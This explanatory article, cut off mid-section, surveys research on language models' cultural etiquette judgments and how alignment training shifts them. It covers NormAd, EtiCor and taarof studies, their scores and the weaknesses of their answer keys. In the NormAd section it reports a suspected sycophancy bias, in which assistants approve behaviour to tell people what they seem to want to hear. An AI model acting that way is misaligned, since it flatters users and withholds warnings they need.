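# How alignment training affects language models' judgments of everyday norms across cultures

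## Everyday norms, model defaults and the stages of training

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions. People ask them about ordinary conduct, such as what to bring to a dinner or whether to take off their shoes at the door, and the right answer often depends on the country. Evason writes in *American Culture*, an entry in an Australian online guide to customs, the Cultural Atlas, that Americans tend to open a gift in front of the giver and expect the recipient to praise it whatever it is. In *Malaysian Culture*, Evason advises against opening a gift at once or in front of the giver, because either side could lose face if it disappoints.

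Researchers have tested how well a model's answers to such questions adjust when the prompt names a country, and whether larger models adjust better when the prompt supplies cultural information. They have also studied whether the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant moves models toward Western or American norms, mostly by measuring opinions or the countries that models mention rather than judgments of etiquette. This last question is especially easy to confuse because people use both "norms" and "Western" in several senses.

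### Norms, values and opinions

An everyday norm is a shared expectation about ordinary conduct, such as greeting, eating, visiting or giving gifts. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) describe social norms as informal, widely shared rules that govern behaviour within a group. People enforce these norms through approval and disapproval, whereas laws carry formal penalties. The researchers distinguish the rules for mundane behaviour in an office or a park from the morally contentious issues, such as abortion and homosexuality, that big international surveys regularly cover.

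The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms helps explain how a question about etiquette can have a right answer. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of her *Norms in the Wild*, she holds that people prefer to follow a norm on the condition that they expect others to follow it and to think people ought to follow it. A visitor who sees nothing wrong with unwrapping a present on the spot can still know that the hosts expect people to wait. A model's norm judgment, meaning its answer to whether a described behaviour is acceptable or what a person should do, can likewise be checked against what people in the relevant country expect.

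The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic personal values, including tradition, benevolence and self-direction. He writes in *Understanding values* that values transcend specific actions and situations, whereas norms and attitudes usually refer to specific ones. He adds that any behaviour typically bears on more than one value, so people trade values off against each other. In the gift example, both customs spare the giver's feelings, but the American recipient does it with praise and the Malaysian by making sure that nobody has to watch a disappointed face. Someone who knew only that both countries value consideration for others could not work out either rule.

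Opinions are positions on public questions. Researchers have a standard source for these too, GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys on politics, media, technology, religion, race and similar topics. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) use it in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* to compare models' answers with those of people in different countries. It works well for that purpose, but it doesn't measure judgments of everyday norms, since a model could match American opinion on every question and still give a guest in Kuala Lumpur good advice about presents.

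Still, studies of norms, values and opinions are cited for the same claim, that language models are culturally Western. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) separate earlier work by what it measured: broad cultural values, contested moral issues such as divorce, and, closer to everyday behaviour, the etiquette situations of NormAd, a test that Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built from Cultural Atlas entries in *NORMAD*. Eriksson and colleagues keep these apart because the pattern of differences between societies can change from one behaviour to the next. The Cultural Atlas entries on the United States and Malaysia show such a change. Americans are freer than Malaysians about opening gifts but less free about visits, since Malaysians commonly call on each other without prior arrangement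 and Americans rarely do, so no single scale from strict to permissive can order the two countries correctly for both behaviours.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The most common yardstick in this literature is a map of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions since the early 1980s. Each country is a point on the map. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the horizontal axis measures how far people plan their lives independently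 of obligations to kin. Countries with similar positions and histories form cultural zones, such as the English-speaking, Protestant European, Confucian and African-Islamic zones. The number of zones varies a little between editions.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed a series of OpenAI models on this map by giving them the ten survey questions from which it is computed. One question asks whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad or a matter of indifference. The researchers first prompted each model to answer as an average human being, without naming a country. This elicits the model's default, which for etiquette means the norm it applies when the prompt names no country or culture. They then prompted it to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, for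 each of 107 countries and territories. For most of the models, they repeated everything with ten variants of the wording and averaged the results.

The answers give the model coordinates (x, y), and its distance from a country at (x₁, y₁) is the straight-line distance, √((x − x₁)² + (y − y₁)²). A small distance means that the model's answers to ten questions, reduced to two numbers, are close to that country's average. Neither axis measures etiquette, and Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour in everyday use.

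The map can also be used only to group countries. Rao and colleagues use its cultural zones this way in their etiquette test. The judgments they test are about manners, so a result reported by zone can be a result about norms.

### Where norms can enter in training

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust a model's parameters so that it better predicts each next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model. Asked whether it is polite to open a present at once, a base model may continue with more questions of the same sort, as a quiz page would, instead of answering. The norms in its continuations come from the people who wrote the text, and the developer has limited control over them. If most of the birthday parties in the text are American, characters in the model's stories will tend to open presents in front of their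 guests, even if the developer never chose that norm.

Alignment training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on prompts paired with example answers so that it produces similar answers. When the examples are instructions, practitioners call this instruction tuning. The model can pick up the norms of whoever writes the answers. People wrote the Open Assistant examples. Another language model generated the Alpaca examples, so a newer model trained on them can pick up the older model's habits.

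The next stage is preference tuning, which usually uses a set of prompts, each with two or more answers and a judgment of which is better. One method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), first requires a reward model. This is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, and it is trained so that the score predicts which answers people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the language model toward the high-scoring ones while limiting the size of each step. When the judgments come from people, this is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

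Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs only individual answers labeled desirable or undesirable, not pairs. Training makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

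Ryan and colleagues point out that developers have far more control over preference training than over pretraining, since they choose who gives feedback, which prompts to include and who supplies the model answers. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, the annotators were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Many open models never had human annotators at this stage. Of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues examine, only Meta's Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. For the other three (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr), OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied the preference judgments, so any annotator's norms would have reached them indirectly, through GPT-4. Annotators can also introduce norms without thinking about culture. For example, an annotator who prefers the more direct of two letters declining an invitation in effect endorses one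 standard of politeness.

Showing that norms entered a model at a given point is much harder than showing that they could have. Tao and colleagues suggest several possible sources for the norms in OpenAI's models: the English wording of the prompts, a skewed training corpus, the values of a US-based development team, the human feedback, and the rule-based reward signals that OpenAI added for GPT-4. They could do little more than conjecture, because OpenAI has published little about how it trained the later models. The English wording is part of the test, not the training. A released assistant (or instruct model) may have a thoroughly Western default that it acquired in pretraining and that alignment training left unchanged or even weakened. Finding out where a default came from requires testing the same model before and after each stage. Ryan and colleagues therefore chose models for which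 earlier versions were available, though Meta never released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat.

### Three claims in one word

The claim that a model is Western may be about its default ratings. To test it, a researcher asks the model to rate many behaviours without naming a country, then computes the average distance between these ratings and each country's. A country's ratings can come from a survey of its people or from the model when the prompt names that country. If the model's ratings for the United States are inaccurate, its default might be very close to them but fairly far from Americans' own ratings. Eriksson and colleagues make both comparisons in their 2026 paper.

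The claim may instead be about accuracy, meaning that when the model is asked about each country by name, it does better on Western ones. The natural measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the model's estimate and the survey mean over all the behaviours, computed separately for each country. Some of that gap may arise because the model is harsher or more lenient than people overall. Eriksson and colleagues therefore subtract each country's average signed gap, which they call the level offset, before comparing the model's accuracy across countries.

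A model's estimates are compressed when they differ less between societies than people's own ratings do. To measure compression for a given behaviour, Eriksson and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey means. A ratio below one means that the model understates the differences. The ratio doesn't show whether the differences run in the right direction. A model that swapped the Malaysian and American ratings, for example, would have the right spread but put the two societies in the wrong order. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between estimates and survey means across societies, which they call cross-cultural accuracy.

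Compression is also not inherently Western, since a model that applied Japanese etiquette worldwide would be just as compressed as one that applied American etiquette worldwide.

### An invented example

Training a model can move these measures in different directions, as the following example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people in two countries rate how acceptable it is to drop in on a friend unannounced, from 0 (never) to 5 (always). Country B represents the United States. Since a base model may not reply with a number, the researcher averages the six possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it.

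| | No country named | Country A | Country B | Difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | – | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Base model | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Same model after alignment training | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The base model's default of 3.2 is about midway between the two peoples, 1.3 points from A and 1.2 from B. After alignment training the default for this behaviour is more American, at 2.2, which is only 0.2 points from B and 2.3 from A. Training also improved the model's adaptation when a country is named. The base model reproduced only 0.5 of the 2.5 points that separate the two countries (20%), and the tuned model reproduces 1.4 (56%). A researcher who never named a country would therefore be right to report that training had Westernized the model, but would miss the progress found by one who always named a country.

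Tuning looks worse when judged by accuracy than by compression. The base model was off by one point for each country. The tuned model is off by only 0.1 for B, the American stand-in, but still by one point for A, so it is now less accurate for A than for B. A user in country A who names the country gets the same answer as before. If they don't name it, the error rises from 1.3 points to 2.3.

Instruction tuning and preference tuning could together produce this combination. Instruction tuning could teach a model to make more use of what the prompt contains, including the name of a country. Preference tuning could pull its answers to questions that name no country toward the views of the people or models that supplied the preference judgments. The model need not have learned anything new about either country.

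However, one behaviour is not enough to establish even that the default has shifted toward American norms. The rating could also fall from 3.2 to 2.2 if training had made the model more disapproving of everything. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher needs behaviours that Americans accept more readily than people in country A do, as they do with opening gifts in the Malaysian comparison. If the tuned model's default rating rises for those behaviours and falls for unannounced visits, the model has moved toward American norms. If both fall, it has probably become stricter overall.

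## NormAd: judging etiquette from 75 countries with more or less context

NormAd is a set of short stories about everyday manners. Each story ends with a question about whether a character behaved acceptably, which a model answers with yes, no or neither. Rao and colleagues vary how much context the model gets. One version of the prompt names only a country, another adds a general value, and a third gives the norm itself, which they call a rule of thumb. The score is the share of answers that match a fixed key.

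NormAd therefore tests how well a model adapts to stated context. The score doesn't show which country's norms a model applies when the prompt names no country. It also doesn't show how a base model would have answered, because every model that Rao and colleagues scored had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and most had also gone through preference tuning.

### Building the stories

NormAd takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas's etiquette pages for 75 countries. Each page groups norms under headings such as eating or visiting, usually with five to ten norms per heading. The researchers sorted the headings into four topics: basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gifts. They put local headings under the topic that fitted best, so basic etiquette includes tipping, British-style pub manners and taarof, the Persian code of politeness.

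Rao and colleagues then gave a version of GPT-4 the norms under one heading and had it write a rule of thumb, a value that generalizes the rule, and a story of at most five sentences. In their instructions, they defined a rule of thumb as something appropriate in the given country but inappropriate in other cultures. The story had to leave out nationalities, places and any explanation of the custom, so that a model being tested would have to rely on the context in the prompt. They also supplied worked examples about invented countries, such as Kalevonia, where guests take off their shoes at the door.

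The researchers requested nine stories for each heading. In three, a character follows the norm (the right answer is "yes"), in three a character breaks it ("no"), and three are neutral. For a neutral story, the researchers took the norm from a country in another zone of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They intended this norm to be irrelevant to what the character does, so the right answer is "neither".

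GPT-4 also did most of the quality control. Over three rounds it checked whether each story was relevant to its rule, and the researchers regenerated the stories that didn't fit their labels. That left 2,726 stories. They discarded 73 more because the rule didn't match the Atlas and 20 because the value wasn't a proper generalization of the rule. Of the remaining 2,633 stories, the correct answer is yes for 943, no for 875 and neither for 815. Random guessing would score 33%, and answering yes every time would score 36%.

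Crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of 300 stories, with three workers per story, and agreed with the researchers' choices 84.2% of the time on average. Agreement among the workers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In majority votes on each question, the workers confirmed 87% of the labels, given the story and the rule, but confirmed only 76% of the values as relevant to the Atlas norms.

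The workers could see the Atlas norms and didn't need to know anything about the country, so their endorsement is evidence that the stories follow the Atlas. This check didn't test whether people in the 75 countries would give the same answers.

### One dinner under three prompts

In one story, set in Egypt, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a dinner party at his friend Tom's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the answer key, this is not socially acceptable.

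| Condition | Information added to the story | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | What Egyptian hosts expect guests to do with the last of their food, and whether Michael did it |
| Value plus country | Egypt; respect and appreciation for the host's effort in preparing and presenting the meal | How Egyptian guests show that appreciation, and whether Michael did |
| Rule of thumb | It is correct to leave a small amount of food to signify abundance and show appreciation | Whether Michael left any food |

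The value gives little help to a model that doesn't know the Egyptian custom. Michael empties his plate to show appreciation, so reading the value gives the model, if anything, more reason to answer yes. The prompt's wording could make this worse, because it presents the value under the heading "rule-of-thumb", as Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, an audit of NormAd's design. A model may then judge Michael by a vague ideal as if it were the local rule.

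When the prompt states the actual rule, it omits the country's name, and the task becomes reading comprehension. A model can answer correctly without knowing anything about Egypt. A correct answer shows that it can apply a norm it has just read, even one that may go against its default.

### How people scored

Two Indian graduate students judged 480 of the stories using the rule of thumb and got 95.6% right. They were correct on 96% of the yes stories, 92% of the no stories and 98% of the neutral ones. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, so their accuracy is a reasonably firm baseline for applying a written rule.

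The human baseline for value plus country is based on much less data. Rao and colleagues recruited three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea and gave each group 12 stories about its own country. The majority answers were right 91.6% of the time. With only 36 stories, each one changes the result by almost three points. If 33 of the 36 answers were right, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The students still scored well above any model in the original study, but they judged only their home countries, while the models judged 75.

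Nobody measured how well people judge etiquette when given only the country. Rao and colleagues' chart nonetheless shows a single human line for both conditions that include a country, so readers could easily conclude that people score about 90% when they see only the word "Egypt". The researchers acknowledge that most people don't know the customs of every culture, and that members of a culture may not know all of its own. They expect more of models, which can learn norms from many countries during training or look them up. That expectation is reasonable for a product with users all over the world, but it doesn't show how far a model given only a country falls short of the people who live there.

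### Model scores in 2024 and 2026

The original results cover older models from 2023 and 2024, including Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Singh and colleagues have since run the test on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Google's Gemini-3.8-flash. They used a corrected release of 2,615 stories, for which NormAd's creators had rewritten 219 of the neutral stories, so small differences between the two sets of scores mean little.

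| Accuracy (%) | Rule of thumb | Value plus country | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| People (small samples) | 95.6 | 91.6 | not measured |
| Best models in the original study | 87.6 (GPT-4), 81.8 (Mistral-7B) | 59–63 | 51–56 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 89.5 | 62.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 92.8 | 71.5 | 65.3 |

GPT-4's score with the rule may be too high, because versions of GPT-4 wrote and screened the stories. The researchers regenerated stories that GPT-4 flagged as inconsistent with their labels, so the final set may favor it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this possible unfair advantage but note that GPT-4 struggled anyway. That answers the concern for the two conditions with a country, where GPT-4 was far from perfect, but not for the rule condition, where Mistral-7B's 81.8% is the safer figure. Scores in the rule condition also varied with model size and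 preference-tuning method (PPO, DPO or KTO).

Rao and colleagues also ran the stories with no context at all. Averaged over the three kinds of story, naming the country raised GPT-4's accuracy from 44% to 49% and Mistral-7B's from 48% to 54%. The models could get most of their right answers without knowing where the story took place, presumably because much of what the characters do, such as greeting everyone in the room, is polite almost anywhere. The gain of five or six points is therefore more informative about how well a model adapts than the 51–56%.

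The overall 2026 scores give a different impression from the scores for the separate kinds of story. Overall, models seem to have learned to apply written rules almost as well as people but to have made little progress with country names. GPT-5.6-luna's 55.9% with the country would have been unremarkable in 2024.

### A habit of answering yes

The five best models in the original study did better on stories where a character follows the norm than on stories where a character breaks it. A model with no cultural knowledge could get the same result by judging every character's behavior acceptable.

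Rao and colleagues suspect an agreement bias, or sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell people what they seem to want to hear. To see how much a model can tell apart despite such a habit, Singh and colleagues dropped the neutral stories, left only yes and no as options, and calculated a statistic called Youden's J:

J = (share of acceptable acts accepted) + (share of violations rejected) − 1

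A model that always answers yes gets a J of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, as does one that always answers no, while perfect answers get 1. With only the country in the prompt, GPT-5.6-luna accepted 97% of the acceptable acts but 40% of the violations, for a J of 0.57. Google's small open model Gemma-4B accepted 51% of the violations and scored 0.43. Not every model accepted violations this often. Gemini-3.8-flash accepted just 8% of them and scored 0.88. Ministral-3B, the smallest model in the group, rejected 90% of the acceptable acts and scored 0.10.

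Sycophancy is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6-luna accepted fewer than 3% of the violations when it was given the rule. A model that was merely biased towards agreeing should have accepted more. More likely, the model had not learned, or did not retrieve, a rule against the act, and so treated the act as acceptable. People abroad do much the same, since most everyday acts break no local rule. This is still bad for users, because the model approves the behaviour they most needed a warning about.

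Even a high J doesn't prove that a model knows a country's etiquette. Singh and colleagues didn't report a run with the country removed, so some of Gemini-3.8-flash's 0.88 score may reflect clues in the stories. The stories are also public, so a newer model may have seen them in training.

### What "neither" means

The five best models in the original study recognized only 42% of the neutral stories even with the rule in the prompt, while people recognized 98%. Rao and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of overconfidence.

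In one of these stories, set in Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house when another friend arrives unexpectedly, and Alex immediately offers the newcomer some of the meal. The attached rule is that it's okay to compliment the food whether or not one likes it. This rule has nothing to do with sharing lunch, so "neither" is a fair answer for someone who has read it. But in the country condition, the model is given only the story and the name "Mexico". If it answers that Alex's behavior is acceptable, as most people probably would, the answer is scored as wrong because the correct answer is still listed as "neither".

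This is the main finding of Singh and colleagues. A story is neutral because of how it relates to a rule, and a prompt that gives only the country leaves out that rule. In the corrected release, the country isn't even the one the story was written for. For example, a story with an Austrian source, about a woman who arrives early, greets her host and thanks her before leaving, is labeled "Peru" and paired with a rule about dressing neatly.

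Given only the country, Gemini-3.8-flash recognized none of the 797 neutral stories, and GPT-5.6-luna recognized 1%. Since neutral stories make up 30.5% of the set, a model that never answers "neither" can't score above 69.5%, and Gemini-3.8-flash's 65.3% is close to that limit. On the yes and no stories alone, Gemini-3.8-flash was right 94% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 80%, compared with 79% in the same run for Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. So on the stories that can be answered from the country alone, one recent model is far better than Mistral-7B and the other is barely better, but the overall score hides most of that difference.

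The two recent models ran under different conditions. Gemini-3.8-flash always reasons before it answers, but Singh and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning for GPT-5.6-luna. Having GPT-5.6-luna write a short rationale first raised its J for the yes and no stories only from 0.57 to 0.60, so a few sentences of reasoning don't close the gap.

Singh and colleagues also tested relevance separately by having the models decide only whether the rule, or the country's norms, had any bearing on the act. The seven models' average J for this decision was 0.63 with the rule, 0.24 with the value and country, and 0.05 with the country alone, which is close to guessing. Their average J for telling acceptable acts from violations fell much less, from 0.88 with the rule to 0.53 with the country alone.

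Even when the rule is given, some of the models' errors come from the wording of the options. NormAd's prompt never explains when to answer "neither". Adding a sentence that reserved this answer for rules that don't apply raised the share of neutral stories that the models recognized from 47% to 80%, though accuracy on the other stories fell by 13 points. A vaguer sentence, which allowed "neither" when the case was not clearly a yes or a no, raised the share to 66%. Much of the original weakness may therefore have come from models avoiding an unexplained option, but not all of it, since the two graduate students had no such difficulty.

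When asked only whether the rule applied, the five small open models were on average 38 percentage points more likely to say it didn't apply if the character had broken it. They seem to have confused "this rule is irrelevant" with "this is wrong". The two larger models didn't make this mistake.

### Why gifts are harder

Models did worst on gifts in both the original study and the 2026 run. When told only the country, the seven models Singh and colleagues tested averaged 47% on gifts and 54% on each of the other three topics, with the three kinds of story weighted equally.

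Rao and colleagues attribute this to the detail in gift customs, which can specify the number of items, their colour and how to present them. In one story, Anna takes 11 roses to a friend who has invited her to dinner. The rule is to give an odd number of flowers but avoid 13. GPT-3.5 judged her gift unacceptable even with the rule in the prompt, so it failed to apply a simple condition. In other stories, the model needed only to be told the custom. GPT-3.5 approved of a guest who cleaned his plate when the prompt gave just the value, but answered correctly when the prompt included the rule about leaving some food.

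Details like these are also hard to guess. Someone who has never heard that a certain number of flowers can be unlucky can't infer it from a general wish to be considerate. In 22 stories, a character breaks a Latin American gift custom. With only the country as context, Gemma-4B approved of the behaviour in all 22, GPT-5.6-luna in 19 and Gemini-3.8-flash in one. The set is small and covers a single region, but it gives an idea of how much current models can differ on questions a traveller might ask.

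### English-speaking and African-Islamic countries

When the prompt included the value and country, the stronger models in the original study, such as GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African-Islamic ones. Weaker models, such as Llama-2-13B, did about equally badly on both. Rao and colleagues suggest that larger size and better training help models use Western cultural cues.

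This pattern in accuracy is partly what one would expect from any test with a floor. A model that is close to guessing everywhere will score about the same in every region, so a gap can open as models improve, even if accuracy rises in every region. The result shows that the gains were uneven, but not that the better models became worse at African-Islamic etiquette or that their defaults moved toward the West.

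The same gap appeared when the prompt contained the rule and no country, which is hard to explain by ignorance of distant customs. Perhaps the models' own expectations interfered, making a rule against emptying one's plate harder to follow than a rule about thanking the host. The rules in the African-Islamic stories may also be more complicated. NormAd wasn't designed to separate these explanations, but a researcher could do so by attaching opposite rules to the same story and checking whether models follow the familiar one more reliably.

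In the 2026 run, the English-speaking zone still scored about five points higher than the African-Islamic zone, with 62.8% against 57.8% when the value and country were given, and 55.1% against 50.4% when only the country was given. But with only the country, the Confucian zone scored highest, at 58.0%, and Latin America lowest, at 49.2%, so Western zones did not all rank above non-Western ones. These scores are averages over seven models, five of them small, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. Singh and colleagues don't base any of their main conclusions on these scores.

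The zones are a rough guide to etiquette because Inglehart and Welzel drew them from survey answers about values. Singh and colleagues used a version that puts Malta and the Philippines in Latin America, although leaving out these two countries changed the Latin American result by less than a point. The zones matter more for the neutral stories, whose construction relies on the assumption that a norm from another zone won't apply. But different zones can share norms. The rule in the Mexican story, that one may praise food one doesn't like, would apply in many countries.

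### What the answer key is made of

The answer key for the yes and no stories is only as reliable as the Cultural Atlas. The Australian broadcaster SBS and the state agency Multicultural NSW produce the Atlas with International Education Services. According to the Cultural Atlas' *Our Process*, researchers draw on published sources, interview community members, show them the draft and send it to outside experts before SBS approves it. Rao and colleagues chose the Atlas because of these checks, but they acknowledge that no single source can represent a culture completely.

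The Cultural Atlas is meant to help people in Australia get along, however, and that affects which customs it describes. According to its *FAQ*, the profiles cover the largest migrant populations in the 2016 Australian census, and most of the community members who contributed live in Australia. The editors say on the *About* page that they describe the environment a first-generation migrant is likely to know, and that they may give extra attention to groups who find it easier to migrate, such as a religious minority. They also note that people who left decades ago may understand their culture differently from those who live there today. Scroope even remarks, in the do's and don'ts of *Egyptian Culture*, that an Egyptian in Australia is likely to be highly educated. So a model that disagrees with the key about Egypt might be right about Cairo, even if the key is right about Egyptians in Sydney.

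The key also ignores differences in how much customs matter. In the Cultural Atlas, *Indian Culture* states emphatically that one should never pass an object with the left hand alone. *Egyptian Culture* more mildly advises leaving a little food on the plate, right after noting that a second helping is a compliment. Yet NormAd's key has the same "no" for Michael's clean plate and for a guest in another story who passes the salt with her left hand. A model that judged the first a small slip and the second a real offence would have no way to express the difference.

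People from the same country don't always agree on these matters. The three Indian students who judged 12 stories about India agreed with a kappa of only 0.41. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticizes culture tests in general for equating nations with cultures, assuming consensus where people disagree, and removing context from the situations they describe. The Atlas team would accept much of this, since they warn that cultures cross national borders and advise against using the profiles to form expectations about an individual.

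Rao and colleagues also acknowledge, in their account of NormAd's limitations, that norms vary by region and social class, that the Atlas records only the dominant version, and that a fixed answer key can reinforce stereotypes and miss changes in those norms. They suggest letting users state their own norms and values, and argue that models should adapt to those preferences rather than impose norms on anyone. The rule-of-thumb condition already comes close to this, because the model only has to follow the rule, whether or not Egyptians really leave food on their plates. The Atlas's weaknesses therefore matter most in the country condition, where the model is given only the country.

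### English stories with English names

All the stories and prompts are in English. Rao and colleagues argue that models have seen far more English than any other language, so testing in English avoids mistaking a weak grasp of another language for ignorance of a custom. They also cite earlier work in which asking about a culture in its own language did not produce better answers. Still, models may give different advice to a user in Cairo who writes in Arabic, and NormAd does not test this.

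The stories also contain more cultural markers than the researchers intended. Their instructions banned countries and nationalities but allowed names, and GPT-4 often chose English ones. In the Egyptian story, Michael is a dinner guest and Tom is the host. In the Indian story, Alice hands a plate to Mark, and the Mexican one is about Alex. Such names could bias a model toward British or American manners even when the prompt names another country, which would lower its scores for Egypt but not for the United States. Rao and colleagues report no test with local names, so it is unclear how much of the gap between zones comes from the names.

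## Etiquette tests for particular regions, and models built for those regions

NormAd has only about 35 stories per country, so a score for any one country is a rough estimate. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur instead collected thousands of statements for each of five large regions, and another team wrote 450 scenarios about a single Persian custom. A third group used NormAd's Indian stories to test whether models built for India judge them better than general-purpose models do.

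### EtiCor and its regional gap

Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi (2023) built *EtiCor* from 36,347 English statements about etiquette, which they gathered from government-aided websites, tour guides, magazines and tweets. They sorted the statements by region and labeled each one acceptable or unacceptable there. About a fifth were easy to label because they began with words like "do" or "do not", and the researchers judged the rest by hand. A model is given a region and a statement, for example that diners in East Asia shouldn't pour soy sauce directly over sushi, and has to answer in one word whether this is good etiquette there. Unlike NormAd, *EtiCor* has no story to interpret and no "neither" option.

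The researchers tested GPT-3.5, the open model Falcon-40B, and Delphi, a smaller model trained specifically on moral and social judgments. The first column of scores below comes from the published label counts and shows what a model would score by always answering "acceptable".

| Accuracy (%) | Always "acceptable" | Delphi | Falcon-40B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe | 69 | 78 | 74 | 62 |
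| India | 52 | 71 | 71 | 52 |
| Latin America | 56 | 69 | 59 | 54 |
| Middle East and Africa | 57 | 65 | 69 | 55 |
| East Asia | 57 | 63 | 67 | 55 |

All three models scored highest on North America and Europe. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the training text came from there. But a model that always answered "acceptable" would also do best on the Western statements, getting 69% of them right, compared with 52–57% elsewhere. GPT-3.5 did no better than that in any region, so its higher Western score isn't evidence that it knew Western etiquette better.

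Delphi and Falcon-40B beat the constant answer, and by the widest margin in India (19 points each, against 9 and 5 respectively in the West). The Western statements left less room for improvement, but Delphi also achieved a larger share of the possible improvement in India (40%) than in the West (30%). These accuracies leave out statements for which a model gave no usable answer, including 806 of the 4,556 Indian statements for Falcon-40B. India stays ahead of the West on this measure even if those count as errors. Falcon-40B was weak on Latin America and Delphi on East Asia, so the regional gaps were not simply between the West and everywhere else.

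Some of the statements also have little to do with manners. One, labeled "unacceptable", describes Ethiopians as shaking hands slowly when greeting each other. Another, filed under North America and Europe, recommends keeping a fire blanket far away to prevent kitchen fires. A model can reject that advice without knowing anything about either continent.

The researchers also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labeled statements, and it reached 87–94% accuracy, depending on the region. A model can evidently learn these labels from a few thousand examples. However, the researchers balanced the two classes partly by generating negated versions of acceptable statements, so BERT may have learned to detect negation as well as breaches of etiquette.

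### EtiCor++ and scores below a coin flip

In *EtiCor++*, Dwivedi, Singh and Modi (2025) enlarged the collection to 47,720 statements and added Chinese, Russian and Māori customs, among others. They tested five newer models: GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini. On the same yes-or-no task, accuracy ranged from 38% to 46% across models and regions, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

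The researchers interpret the slightly higher scores for the West as bias. Averaged over the five models, the West scored 45%, India 44%, and East Asia and Latin America 41% each. GPT-4o did best on India. But GPT-4o and Gemini judged only 200 statements per region, so their scores have a margin of error of about seven points either way, and differences this small mean little.

A bigger problem emerges from the F1 scores, which the researchers published alongside the accuracies. Let TP be the share of all statements that are acceptable and that the model accepted, FP the share that are violations it accepted, and FN the share that are acceptable but that it rejected. Then

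F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If a model never correctly rejects a violation, all its correct answers are about acceptable statements. As shares of all answers, true positives then equal the accuracy a, and false positives plus false negatives equal 1 − a, so F1 = 2a / (1 + a). GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.42 on the West gives 0.59, which matches the published F1. All ten regional scores for GPT-4o and Gemini fit this formula to within 0.01. Either these two models accepted almost every violation, or the samples they judged contained almost none. Either way, the scores don't measure how well the models tell good manners from bad.

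Another task in EtiCor++ is more relevant to which region a model defaults to. The model is given a statement that doesn't name a region and has to identify where it belongs. When Gemini was wrong, it chose North America and Europe 65% of the time, and Phi-3.5 did so 57% of the time. GPT-4o's errors were split more evenly, with 38% for North America and Europe and 36% for the Middle East and Africa. Gemma-2 most often chose India and Llama-3.1 East Asia, so the models didn't share a Western bias.

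Even for Gemini, this is evidence about which region the model associates with a custom, not which custom it would recommend to someone who names no country. Many customs also belong to several regions. The statement that seniority and rank are extremely important in business counts as East Asian, but it would also be good advice in many Indian offices.

Dwivedi and colleagues also had the models write etiquette statements and measured how often these contradicted one another. Four of the five models were more consistent about India than about the West, but a model can be consistent because it repeats a stereotype. Words such as "traditional" and "spicy" were typical of Llama-3.1's statements about India, while "egalitarian" and "independent" were typical of those about Europe.

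### Taarof: when thanking someone is the wrong answer

In taarof, the Persian code of politeness, people make offers they may not expect others to accept and decline things they may well want. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested language models on taarof with 450 role-play scenarios set in Iran, on topics such as gifts, compliments and paying the bill. GPT-4 wrote some of the scenarios as variations on the researchers' originals, and five native speakers reviewed all of them. Taarof is expected in 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest.

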